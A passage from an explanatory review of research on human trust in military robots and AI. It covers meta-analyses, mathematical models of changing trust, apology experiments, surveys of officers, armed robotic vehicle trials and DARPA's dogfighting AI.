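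The biggest change was in the human factors, whose average group difference was now 0.49, almost as large as the 0.53 for the automation itself (both figures are g, a version of d corrected for small samples). The correlations with trust were still stronger for the machine than for the person, at 0.41 and 0.16, or about 17 and 3 per cent of the variance. There were too few results on the environment to calculate an average. Some of the change in the human factors may come from including all kinds of automation, so it does not show that people's characteristics had become more important to trust in robots.

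Hancock, Kessler and colleagues' *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), which had a co-author at the Air Force Research Laboratory, updated the evidence on robots. It kept the three groups of factors (machine, person and situation) and found factors in each group that significantly affected trust. Both later reviews therefore supported the view that the person's characteristics affect trust, although these had seemed almost irrelevant in 2011.

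### The machine

Reliability is the best-supported single factor, but the 2011 evidence for it is weaker than the averages suggest. Only one of the two experiments behind the d of 0.71 varied reliability. That experiment was Jennifer Ross's 2008 doctoral thesis on decision aids, and the effect sizes in its nine comparisons ranged from −0.08 to 1.12, with most above 0.5. The other experiment varied how a robot moved near bystanders, who generally trusted slow movements more than fast ones.

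Some of the correlations for performance may not concern robots. The highest, 0.86, came from a paper on pilots' opinions of cockpit automation, and the next five, from 0.48 to 0.69, came from a paper on automation and the detection of deception, although Hancock and colleagues had meant to exclude studies of automated decision aids. The conclusion that reliability matters is probably still right, since Scielzo and Lin's participants also trusted their simulated wingmen much more when the recommendations were good. But the exact size of the effect for robots is uncertain.

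Predictability is different from reliability. Suppose two scout robots each assess 90 buildings out of 100 correctly, but one makes all its mistakes in smoke while the other makes them at random. A squad leader can plan around the first robot's mistakes by sending soldiers instead whenever there is smoke, but she can't plan around the second robot's.

The Army sent an armed ground robot called SWORD to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field, according to a paper that Hancock and colleagues cite. Malfunctions had made the robot move unexpectedly, and the soldiers did not trust it to behave safely. The case fits the idea that unpredictable behaviour destroys trust, but the malfunctions also made the robot unreliable. The pooled data can't separate the effects of predictability and reliability, because the only correlations for predictability (0.48 and 0.68) came from the paper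 on detecting deception.

Errors also differ in kind. If a scout robot raises a false alarm about a gunman in an empty room, the squad loses time, but if it misses a gunman who is there, somebody may die. Both count as one mistake in a single accuracy figure, though a squad leader has good reason to treat them differently. Hancock and colleagues found little evidence on how robots' false alarms and failures affect trust.

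For weapons, the closest evidence comes from surveys of the public. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites work by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka on Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons. Support depended most on how prone the weapons were to error, and it fell furthest when the error was hitting the wrong target. This suggests that people care about what a mistake does as well as how often it happens, although approving of a weapon is different from trusting it as its operator.

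A robot's appearance and manner had almost no correlation with trust in the 2011 analysis (0.03), but their average effect in the experiments was d = 0.47. One reason is that the two analyses covered different attributes. Many of the correlations concerned how human a robot seems, and the 12 from Ross's thesis ranged only from −0.29 to 0.17. Several experiments compared a robot in the same room with one seen remotely or on a screen, and people trusted the robot in the room more, with differences between 0.37 and 1.45.

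Being in the same room does not make a robot any more accurate, so this extra trust may be overtrust. Scout robots are meant to go where soldiers are not, so soldiers would often see them only on a tablet and may undertrust them. Politeness can also mislead people. Hancock and colleagues cite work by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller which suggests that it can make up for low reliability in people's eyes. But in two of the pooled experiments, people trusted the less sociable robot more.

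The evidence on autonomy is mixed. Three studies in the 2011 analysis correlated trust with the level of automation, and all the correlations were positive, from 0.18 to 0.86. Another study found that people trusted a robot more when they could adjust its level of automation themselves (d was 0.35). The military officers Lushenko surveyed preferred AI that left a person some control. These findings could all hold if people like a machine to do more of the work but want to be able to take over. A pilot can usually disconnect a faulty autopilot, but nobody may be able to stop a fully autonomous weapon in time.

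### The person

The 2011 average for the person, a d of −0.02, is a misleading measure of how much people's characteristics matter, because it combines a difference between the sexes with a difference between age groups. One study found almost no difference between men and women (0.01). The other, on domestic robots, found that young adults trusted the robots much more than older adults did (−0.88). These would average −0.02 only if the first study had about 97 per cent of the weight, which seems implausible. The minus sign is also arbitrary, since it depends on which age group the researchers subtracted from the other.

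Hancock and colleagues' average correlation of 0.09 between trust and features of the person has a similar problem. It pools 17 correlations that range from −0.52 to 0.77 and cover subjects as different as personality, attention to the task and attitudes towards robots, so it is a poor guide to how any one of these relates to trust.

*Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) offers a more useful scheme. It reviews 127 studies published between 2002 and 2013 and divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the person's own state at the time. Learned trust comes from experience with automation. Two soldiers may therefore rate the same robot differently on their first day with it because of their dispositions,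 and their ratings may converge or diverge as they see it work.

Hancock and colleagues also summarised findings from the wider literature that they did not pool. People who are very confident in their own ability are less likely to trust a robot, while people with little confidence are more likely to trust it too much. Experts are less likely than novices to trust a system blindly. A sergeant who has cleared fifty buildings may therefore be slow to accept a scout robot's report, and a new recruit may accept it too quickly. If so, the two would need different training to use the same robot.

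Extroverts tend to trust robots more than introverts do. Lee and See reported that people who are generally trusting may also be better at matching their trust to how well the automation works. One possible reason is that people have to use a machine to learn when it works, and distrustful people may never use it.

### The situation

In the 2011 experiments, environmental factors had a larger average effect on trust (d = 0.47) than personal factors, but part of the gap comes from how the researchers assigned plus and minus signs. Chinese participants trusted a robot more than German participants did in one study (1.70), and American participants trusted a robot more than Chinese participants did in two others (0.29 and 0.19). All three differences counted as positive, regardless of which nationality trusted the robot more. Among the personal factors, the difference between young and old adults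 counted as negative. The environmental average therefore shows that ratings differed between countries, but not which cultures trust robots more. The correlations between environmental factors and trust were weak (0.11 on average).

The type of task had some effect on trust. In one experiment, people trusted a robot more when they worked on a task with it than when it helped them gather information, as scout robots do (d = 0.52).

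Workload and danger matter most to armed forces, but there is the least evidence about how these two factors affect trust. Hancock and colleagues listed workload, multitasking and task complexity among the gaps in the research. In a later simulator study, Scielzo and Lin found that workload had only a weak effect on trust.

Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. This suggests that people become more reluctant to depend on an uncrewed machine as the consequences of failure become more serious, even if the machine has not changed. But the soldiers may have preferred a pilot for other reasons, such as a belief that a pilot will take greater risks for troops in trouble.

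### Trust with nothing at stake

Lee and See's definition of trust requires that a person could be harmed, so a student who rates a robot in a laboratory without facing any risk may not be showing trust at all. Hancock and colleagues accepted this point and called their data "only weakly diagnostic" of what soldiers do in the real world. The studies they pooled asked whether people would trust a robot in a risky situation, but none made anyone's life depend on a machine.

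McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, examined what participants had at stake in later experiments. They pooled 21 studies published between 2011 and 2020, none selected for a military setting, and sorted them by how the participant was vulnerable. After excluding four extreme results, they found an average effect on trust of g = 0.33.

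| What makes the participant vulnerable | Studies | Average effect on trust (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a robot whose competence is uncertain | 7 | 0.49 |
| Gives the robot personal information | 4 | 0.26 |
| Plays a game with some financial risk | 5 | 0.26 |
| Works close to a large, heavy robot | 3 | 0.13 |

Only the effect in the first row differed significantly from zero. McKenna and colleagues concluded that designers should concentrate on performance and that people do not easily trust large robots. But they found no significant difference between the four groups (p = 0.53), so the ranking in the table could easily be due to chance. Two of the four results they removed were strongly negative and came from a single study of a large robot. Removing them raised the average in the last row.

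Another problem with the advice about performance is that few of the studies in the first row compared a robot that worked well with one that worked badly. Most varied the robot's voice, where it looked or what it said. In one study, people playing a game with a robot trusted one that admitted weakness more than one that made neutral remarks (g = 0.81). This suggests that a robot's manner affects trust when people depend on it, but it does not show that better performance does.

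This evidence doesn't settle whether people trust a machine when they have nothing to lose. McKenna and colleagues had no group of studies with nothing at stake, and their effect sizes measure how much a change in the robot altered trust, not how much trust people had. One of the card games varied the level of risk, but McKenna and colleagues used its comparison between kinds of information instead. A direct test would give everyone the same robot, put something valuable at risk for half of them, and compare the two groups' trust.

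Safety precautions also limit what researchers can learn about physical danger. In experiments with large robots, a hidden person often controls the machine or stands ready to stop it, so the participant is in little real danger. McKenna and colleagues cite interviews in which robotics experts said researchers tend to understate the physical risks.

Laboratory ratings seem to show what people expect of a machine. Those expectations are part of trust, since a squad leader who thinks her robot will miss a gunman is unlikely to trust its report. But an experiment without danger can't show whether a leader who expects the robot to work would still feel confident in it when her squad's lives were at stake.

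### What senior officers say they would trust

Researchers can at least question people who have commanded in dangerous places. In October 2023, Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed senior officers studying there and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55 and had served for decades. The armed forces choose their generals and admirals from officers like these.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which tests several features at once. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy, and rated each one from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). A computer randomly chose the values of nine attributes in each description. For example, one description might present an airborne system for strikes with moderate precision, and another a ground system for collecting intelligence with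 maximum precision.

Because the computer sets every attribute independently, the researcher can examine one attribute while the other eight balance out over many descriptions. The effect of precision, for example, is the difference between the average rating of systems with maximum precision and that of systems with moderate precision. Asking about the nine attributes separately would require many more respondents, which is a serious problem with such a small and senior group.

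| Attribute | What varied | Effect on officers' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strikes or non-lethal tasks | Higher for intelligence (+0.07) and protection (+0.05) than for strikes |
| Precision | Moderate, substantial or maximum | Higher for maximum than for moderate (+0.11) |
| Autonomy | Some human control or full autonomy | Higher with some human control |
| Civilian deaths | Number killed | Higher with less harm to civilians |
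| Friendly forces | Number saved | Higher with more protection |
| Mission | Low, medium or high contribution | Higher with a greater contribution |
| Regulation | None, domestic or international | Higher with international regulation |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | Not among the factors that shaped trust |
| Other users | Adversaries, allies or partners | Not among the factors that shaped trust |

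Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so an effect of 0.11 equals 0.44 points on the original five-point scale. On average, officers rated systems with maximum precision 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59, or about 3.8 and 3.4 out of 5. Using AI for intelligence rather than strikes had a smaller effect, about 0.3 points. The effect for protection was smaller still and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis.

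The officers answered carefully, giving the same answer 87 per cent of the time when Lushenko showed them the same description twice. He argues that the results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines without question. The results show that officers distinguish between systems when they have time to read a description, but deference is a behaviour, and an officer who says she distrusts an imprecise system might still follow it in a crisis.

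The officers' preference for international regulation may reflect something other than trust, which Lushenko defines as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. He separates this from judging the technology legitimate. Regulation does not in itself make a system more accurate, but officers may have assumed that a regulated system had passed stricter tests, or they may have given higher ratings to systems they thought more acceptable. Lushenko also suggests that international rules might spread the blame if civilians died. The descriptions told officers how many civilians the system had killed and how much it had helped the mission, outcomes that nobody knows when deciding whether to use it.

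Lushenko presents the findings as evidence about AI that helps leaders make strategic decisions. But the descriptions mention strikes, precision and platforms, so some officers may have pictured a drone rather than software that advises a general. Either way, they gave opinions about an imaginary system rather than working with a real one. Lushenko thinks the same attitudes probably extend to battlefield machines, because these officers also plan battles, but the survey did not test this.

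## How trust changes with use and spreads through a team

Unlike the officers in Lushenko's survey, soldiers who work with a real robot can change their minds as they watch it succeed and fail. A single rating can't show whether their trust is rising or falling. Two squad leaders might both rate their trust in a scout robot at 6 out of 10, one after her trust rose slowly over a month of good reports, and the other after his fell because of two bad reports in a week. A month later, their ratings may be far apart.

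Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, objected that most research takes a "snapshot" view of trust, usually measuring it with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. With partial funding from the Army Research Laboratory, they developed an alternative, a mathematical model that estimates a person's trust from the machine's record of successes and failures.

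### A model of changing trust

The model represents a person's experience of a machine with two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones. Trust is a/(a + b), so it lies between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts, or weights, vary from person to person, as do the starting values of a and b, which represent what someone thought of the machine before using it.

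Suppose a squad leader starts with a = b = 2 and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 3.

| What happens | a | b | Trust, a/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She receives the robot | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Five successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| One failure | 7 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Eleven more successes | 18 | 5 | 0.78 |

One failure removes about 70 per cent of the trust she gained from five successes, and it takes eleven more successes to restore it. If the failure had come after 50 successes, her trust would have fallen only from 0.96 to 0.91, because one event has less effect when the totals are large. This matches earlier findings that trust becomes more stable as people gain experience with a machine. The totals a and b define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely she is to give each rating between 0 and 1. Its average is a/(a + b), and the curve usually gets narrower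 as the totals grow.

The model also predicts where trust will settle. If the squad leader used the scout robot only on clear days, when it is right 95 per cent of the time, her trust would settle at about 0.86, and if she used it only in smoke, when it is right 70 per cent of the time, at about 0.44. With equal weights for success and failure, it would settle at 0.95 and 0.70, the robot's true success rates. A heavier weight on failure therefore keeps trust below the success rate however long she uses the robot. This isn't necessarily undertrust, because a trust rating doesn't have to equal a probability. A leader whose squad could die because of one wrong "clear" has good reason to count failures more heavily.

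Guo and Yang estimated the weights from an earlier experiment in which 39 people worked with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones and checked the drones' images for threats, but could see the display for only one of these tasks at a time. The drones' threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes.

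Failures can affect trust more than successes even when the weights are equal. If a is 7, b is 2 and both weights are 1, another success raises trust by 0.02 and a failure lowers it by 0.08, because there have been fewer failures so far. The estimated weights suggest that most participants reacted to failure more strongly than this.

To test the model, Guo and Yang predicted each participant's ratings using data from the other 38, the participant's own first ten ratings, and one in every ten ratings after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The comparison was not entirely fair to the older models, because Guo and Yang restricted them to data on the machine's performance, and one of them normally also uses the operator's behaviour. They also did not test the simplest alternative, assuming that trust stays at the last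 reported level, which might have worked well because most people's trust settled early in the experiment.

The model poorly describes two kinds of people, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators" and "disbelievers". The oscillators' trust swung up and down throughout the experiment, while the four disbelievers almost always reported very low trust. Neither group seemed to respond to the machine's record, so predictions based on that record are of little use for them.

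Guo and Yang also assumed that a machine's ability stays the same, that every task ends in either success or failure, and that the person learns the result immediately. In the model, a missed gunman therefore lowers trust exactly as much as a false alarm. All the data came from sessions of about an hour, so the study can't show how trust changes over a month in the field.

### Explanations and apologies after a mistake

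In Guo and Yang's model, only further successes can restore trust after a failure. Some designers hope to restore it faster by having the machine explain itself or apologise. Kox tested this in a series of experiments that TNO ran for the Dutch Ministry of Defence (*Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, 2025).

In one experiment, 66 people, most of them students, played a game in which they were short of ammunition and had to return to base with a four-legged robot. The robot first correctly advised them to take shelter. It then advised them to move forward, and they ran into an enemy soldier. Afterwards, a synthetic voice told every participant that the advice had been wrong. Some also heard an explanation that the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon and the robot had misclassified him. Others heard "I am really sorry", and a further group heard both.

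Average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 on a seven-point scale after the ambush, then rose to 4.44 after the message. The recovery was statistically significant only among people who heard both the explanation and the regret. It narrowly missed significance with regret alone (p = 0.056) and was not significant with the explanation alone. Kox concluded that expressing regret was crucial.

The evidence for this is weak because the groups already differed before anyone heard a message. After the ambush, the group that would later hear both parts trusted the robot less than the groups that would hear only one, so its trust had more room to recover. Kox acknowledges that, in the end, people who heard neither part trusted the robot more than people who heard both.

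The messages also had no detectable effect on how willing people said they were to follow the robot's advice. When the robot told them to take shelter, their average willingness was 5.85 out of 7 before the mistake and 4.43 after it.

Kox then compared 64 civilians with 65 military participants. Both groups watched videos of two house searches in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. In each house, the drone missed a danger, either a thief or a smoking bomb. Half the participants then heard an apology that combined regret with a technical explanation, such as a faulty signal from the infrared camera. In one of the two houses, the drone also stated how certain it was, for example that a floor was clear "with 70% certainty".

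Civilians' trust recovered by 0.80 points on a six-point scale after an apology and by 0.34 points without one. The apology had no significant effect among the military participants. Some of them said afterwards that soldiers readily admit to misjudging a situation but rarely say sorry, which could explain the result. But Kox analysed the two groups separately, and a significant effect in only one of them does not show that the apology affected them differently. The groups also differed in gender, since all the military participants were men and nearly half the civilians were women.

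Stating a level of certainty raised average trust by 0.26 points among civilians and 0.19 among military participants. The percentages were scripted and each drone gave only three pieces of advice, so the experiment can't show whether the percentages made people's trust more accurate or just higher.

In another experiment, the robot surprised people without making an obvious mistake. Kox and her colleagues had 82 people practise a mission in which a robot led them over a bridge to collect supplies. On the real mission, the robot left the planned route. It told half the participants that the river had dried up and that there was a faster way across, and it told the other half nothing. Trust fell when the robot was silent and held steady when it explained the detour. Immediately afterwards, trust differed between the two groups by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The messages did not noticeably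 increase participants' workload.

The detour then either got the team to the supplies two minutes early or led them to quicksand, which made the mission fail. At the end, people whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. The explanation did not reduce the effect of failure.

Just before participants learned the outcome, the explanation had protected their trust whether the detour would succeed or fail. Those heading for quicksand could not have known that the explanation was wrong, so their steady trust did not reflect the quality of the robot's decision.

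Kox says that maximum trust is not the goal, and that repairing trust is most relevant when people lose trust in a machine that deserves it. But a designer who programs a robot to apologise after every mistake will also restore trust that people were right to lose. An apology doesn't help a squad leader predict how the robot will perform next time. An explanation can be more useful if it helps her predict the next mistake. For example, if she knows that the robot misclassifies enemies who carry allied weapons, she can send a soldier to check when that mistake is likely.

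### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that repairing trust is only one part of managing it. They propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task. The amount of trust a team needs can change during a mission. A squad leader may trust a robot enough to let it search a building, but not enough to let it decide whether to keep watching a target or help a civilian escape.

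If trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it, for example with an explanation, or reduce the trust the task requires by giving a person more control over the robot, up to steering it remotely. Webb and Hunt also want teams to dampen trust when a robot's abilities no longer suit the task. Before the mission, the team would agree when control should pass from the robot to a person.

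Giving a person more control of the robot has an advantage over an apology, because people then depend less on the robot even if their opinion of it doesn't change. A leader who doubts the robot's judgement can steer it herself and check the camera feed instead of relying on its report of "clear". But this takes time, and she has little to spare when the squad is under fire.

The weakness of the proposal is that cooperation may require more trust than the robot deserves. If a mission requires soldiers to act on reports from a robot that is often wrong, raising their trust enough for them to do so creates overtrust. Dampening could prevent this only if the team had good estimates of both the soldiers' trust and the robot's ability during the mission. Webb and Hunt suggest estimating trust from signs such as gaze or how closely people and robots synchronise their movements. Their proposal is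 an outline, and they have not tested the whole system on a mission.

### Crews with armed robotic vehicles

Much of the research on how trust changes concerns one person and one machine, but armies want to give robots to whole crews. In 2020 the US Army had a platoon try out armed robotic combat vehicles in a Soldier Operational Experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. Eight soldiers served as operators and gunners for the robotic vehicles from inside modified armoured vehicles, which another four soldiers operated.

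The experiment built on Wingman, an earlier Army demonstration in which the Army Research Laboratory studied gunnery crews that used both crewed and uncrewed vehicles. As in Wingman, the researchers combined several kinds of measure, which the laboratory also recommends in its measurement toolkit. At Fort Carson they collected live-fire scores, questionnaires, audio recordings from inside the vehicles, and comments from reviews held after the exercises.

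The four crews of the robotic vehicles reached the qualifying score of 70 points in 23 of 28 recorded engagements, and the least experienced crew had four of the five failures. But the soldiers gave the robotic vehicles low ratings on a scale from 1 (very low agreement) to 7 (very high agreement).

| Quality of the robotic vehicle | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
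| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The crews could shoot well with vehicles they distrusted because they did many of the tasks by hand, even after substantial training with the automated functions. Their scores are thus a poor measure of how well those functions worked. A commander who saw only the scores might conclude that the crews were working well with the autonomous vehicles, when they were avoiding much of the automation.

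In the reviews, soldiers said they were worried about safety and reliability. The displays had technical faults, and the vehicles could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. Brewer and colleagues describe some of the soldiers' trust as "less than optimal", but say many features were still under development. They do not report how often the automated functions failed, so we cannot tell whether the soldiers trusted the vehicles too little or about the right amount. There were so few soldiers that the gap between operators and gunners could reflect one or two people's opinions.

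The researchers also transcribed four of the firing runs and used software to count the types of words the crews spoke. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", typically made up 6 to 8 per cent of what they said, compared with about 2.7 per cent of ordinary language. The figure was about 4 per cent in the run with the lowest score. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words could indicate how well a team is working. But four runs are too few to establish a pattern, and a crew that has trouble finding its targets may have less to report. The word counts also don't show whether the crew trusted the vehicle.

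### How one person's trust affects another's

Gunners gave the vehicles' autonomous capability low marks and saw the self-driving function as a problem, even though they did not use it to control the vehicles. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners. But the gunners could also have formed their own opinion by watching the vehicle move slowly, so the ratings can't prove that distrust spread from one crew member to another.

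*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), partly funded by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, studied this kind of influence directly. It extended the earlier model to include indirect experience, which is what a person learns about a robot from a teammate. When a teammate reports more trust in the robot than the listener has, the model raises the listener's total of good experiences, a, and when the teammate reports less, it raises the total of bad experiences, b. The increase is the gap between their levels of trust, multiplied by how much the listener trusts the teammate and by a personal weight.

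The squad leader's trust in the robot has fallen to 0.58, with a = 7 and b = 5. A corporal whom she trusts at 0.8 tells her that his own trust in the robot is 0.9, which is 0.32 higher than hers. If her weight for good news is 4, a rises by 4 × 0.8 × 0.32, or about 1, the same as if she had seen one success herself. Her trust rises to 0.62. If she trusted the corporal at only 0.2, it would rise to just 0.59. Two people who already agree don't change each other's trust, because the gap is zero.

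To test the model, Guo and colleagues had 15 pairs of people search for threats with two simulated drones, one right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, the computer randomly assigned one drone to each person. Afterwards, participants rated the drone they had used and passed the rating to their partner, who updated their own rating of that drone.

The model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. Without partners' ratings, the errors were 0.085 and 0.107. This suggests that people do take a partner's rating into account, which makes sense when they have no other information about a drone. But Guo and colleagues tested the model on the same ratings they had used to fit it. The full model has six adjustable parameters for each person and drone, compared with four in the simpler version, and only 16 ratings to fit. Extra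 parameters usually improve the fit even if they would not improve predictions. As in the earlier study, the model could not reproduce the ratings of people whose trust swung up and down.

Guo and colleagues assumed that teammates report their trust honestly and as a single number. They encouraged cooperation by paying a bonus based on the pair's joint performance. In a squad, a private may hesitate to contradict a sergeant who likes the robot. Even an honest report can mislead. For example, a corporal who has used a scout robot only on clear days may persuade the squad leader to trust it in smoke.

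### Swift trust in new teams

Webb and Hunt use the term "swift trust" for the provisional confidence that lets a team start working together before its members have any shared experience. Their example is an emergency in which people who have never met must work with an unfamiliar type of robot.

Swift trust depends partly on the surroundings, a person's general tendency to trust, and superficial cues. It also depends on "imported information", what people already know or believe when they join the team. This includes stereotypes, certificates and experience with the organisation that supplies the robot. A soldier may trust a robot she has never seen because her army issued it, and this trust can be well calibrated if the army tests its equipment thoroughly.

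In Guo and Yang's model, swift trust corresponds to the starting values of a and b. Suppose a newcomer starts with a = 8 and b = 2, while an experienced operator has built up a = 80 and b = 20. Both have a trust level of 0.8. After one failure with a weight of 3, the newcomer's trust falls to 0.62, but the experienced operator's falls only to 0.78. Both would have scored the same on a questionnaire before the mission, so their scores would not have shown how fragile the newcomer's trust was.

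### Simulating a whole team

Experiments with large teams are expensive, so some researchers simulate them instead. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) describes a program that simulates teams of 2 to 10 people and robots. The simulated people gain or lose trust as robots succeed or fail at tasks, and the user can change, for example, the robots' reliability or how much team members communicate. Kalluri intends it to help organisations spot overtrust and undertrust before they field a team.

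Kalluri calls the program "empirically-validated", but tested it against published correlations between trust and other factors, not against data from real teams. The correlations came from Hancock and colleagues' 2021 update of their meta-analysis. The simulated correlations fell within the published margins of error for four of the eight factors. Their order roughly matched the published order, with a rank correlation of 0.833, where 1 would be a perfect match.

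The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the eight targets have only four different values. Kalluri used 0.45, the meta-analysis's single figure for robot attributes, as the target for transparency, warmth and communication, and 0.22 for three other factors. The paper also gives the number of studies in the meta-analysis as 69 in one place and 142 in another.

Even a perfect match would not show that the program predicts how trust changes, because many different accounts of how trust rises, falls and passes between teammates could produce the same correlation between reliability and trust. The simulation did badly on the one benchmark that concerns change. Kalluri cites a finding that failures reduce trust about 1.5 times as much as successes increase it, but the simulated ratios ranged from 0.07 to 0.55. Trust gains therefore outweighed losses overall, which Kalluri attributes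 to trust repair continuing throughout the simulation.

In the simulation, trust was highest, at 73.2, in a scenario with an unreliable robot, where teams completed only 33.4 per cent of their tasks. Kalluri presents this as evidence that trust can be high even when performance is poor. But if the simulated people regain trust too easily after failures, they will also tend to trust bad robots too much. The soldiers at Fort Carson, by contrast, gave very low ratings to vehicles with technical problems. A proper test would compare the simulation with repeated ratings from every member of a real crew, alongside a record of what the robots did and what the crew members told each other.

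## Testing pilots' trust in real aircraft

Flight tests can expose pilots to the danger that Hancock and colleagues found missing from laboratory studies, because a pilot who depends on an unreliable machine in a real jet can die. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme studied trust in AI that manoeuvres an aircraft in combat. The Air Force and NASA studied trust in a much simpler system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive.

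### Why DARPA chose dogfights

In a dogfight, two aircraft manoeuvre at close range until one can shoot the other. The programme's idea was for an AI to do this flying while the pilot managed the wider battle. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, calls dogfighting "the problem to solve" so that testers could start flying with AI, and says the lessons apply to any task an autonomous aircraft might do (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). Dogfighting also makes trust easier to study, since a pilot who stops watching takes an obvious risk.

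The programme began with a simulated contest between AI pilots from eight teams. The winner then beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) credits the win to the AI's aiming and decision making. But Javorsek, an Air Force colonel who then directed the US operational test team for the F-35 fighter, also warned that testers should expect reality to differ from the simulation.

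Javorsek compared air combat with self-driving cars. Car companies had spent about 20 years driving thousands of vehicles hundreds of millions of miles, with a person ready to take over, and they counted the miles between takeovers, or "disengagements". He noted that it would take 275 million miles to show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as a human driver. The Air Force had one suitable test aircraft and very few flight hours.

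That figure comes from a statistical rule. If an event has not happened in n miles, its rate is below about 3 in n, with 95 per cent confidence. American drivers have roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to go about 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or 275 million, miles without a death to show that it was no more deadly. No air force could fly that much with an experimental AI. Javorsek wanted to turn whole squadrons of crewed aircraft into test aircraft and count the hours between disengagements.

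However, disengagements depend on the pilot as well as the AI. A long gap between disengagements could mean that the AI flies well or that the pilot has stopped paying attention, so researchers also need to know what the pilot is doing while the AI is in control.

### Reading trust from where a pilot looks

In March 2021 the University of Iowa announced, in *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting*, that its Operator Performance Laboratory was collecting trust data during flights in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. *Automating Flight Control*, a trade report on the trials, reports that the AI generated flight control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit executed them. Sensors recorded the test pilot's physiological responses and head direction.

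The method gives the pilot a mission commander's task, of the kind that might keep a pilot busy in a larger battle, while the AI is supposed to fly a dogfight. In Javorsek's outline of the method, an eye tracker on the helmet helps show how the pilot divides attention between the two. Researchers treat attention to the mission task as a sign of trust and frequent checks on the dogfight as a sign of doubt.

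Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, tested this idea with nine pilots from the Test Pilot School, which also funded the work. The researchers recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task during nine short combat scenarios in live flight. They proposed measuring trust by whether pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and how hard they were working mentally. They compared these measures with conventional trust ratings and concluded that trust could be measured in real time during a dogfight.

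Even if every pilot flew all nine scenarios, the study would have only 81 observations, all from nine people with unusually thorough training in judging aircraft. Test pilots may check an unfamiliar system more systematically than squadron pilots would. Highland and colleagues did not sort the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, but left that to later work.

There are many reasons to glance at a dogfight other than doubting the AI:

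- The fight may have become more dangerous. An opponent close behind is worth watching no matter who is flying. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, an Iowa thesis, set out to find how the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions affect pilots' workload.
- The mission task may be too easy to fill the time, or so hard that the pilot has no time to look up.
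- Turning the head hurts. In a turn at 5 g, a head and helmet weighing 6 kg load the neck as if they weighed 30 kg. Lingscheid, Albracht and colleagues (2025), in *Real-flight observations of head and trunk movements of fast jet pilots*, concluded that some of the pilots' movements seemed to serve to reduce neck strain. A pilot who stops looking over a shoulder may be protecting their neck.
- The pilot may trust the safety pilot. In the L-29, a human had the controls and could presumably refuse a dangerous command, so even someone who thought the AI was hopeless could look away without much fear.

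The last of these is the most serious for the L-29 flights, because it affects the whole experiment rather than particular moments. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cautions that a glance is informative only when trust is relevant to it, and that measures based on the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by keeping the manoeuvre and mission task the same while changing how well the AI flies. If pilots then looked up more often when the AI flew badly, the danger of the manoeuvre, the effort of the task and neck strain could not easily explain the difference.

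### When trust in a dogfighting AI is too high

SoarTech, an American software company, led the first phase of the programme's work on trust, with Iowa's laboratory among its partners. In Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the company's senior scientist Lauren Reinerman-Jones says winning users' acceptance is harder than people think, especially where safety is at stake. But SoarTech said it aimed to match pilots' trust to the AI's abilities, so that they take over when the AI does something it shouldn't and leave it in control when it is better at the task.

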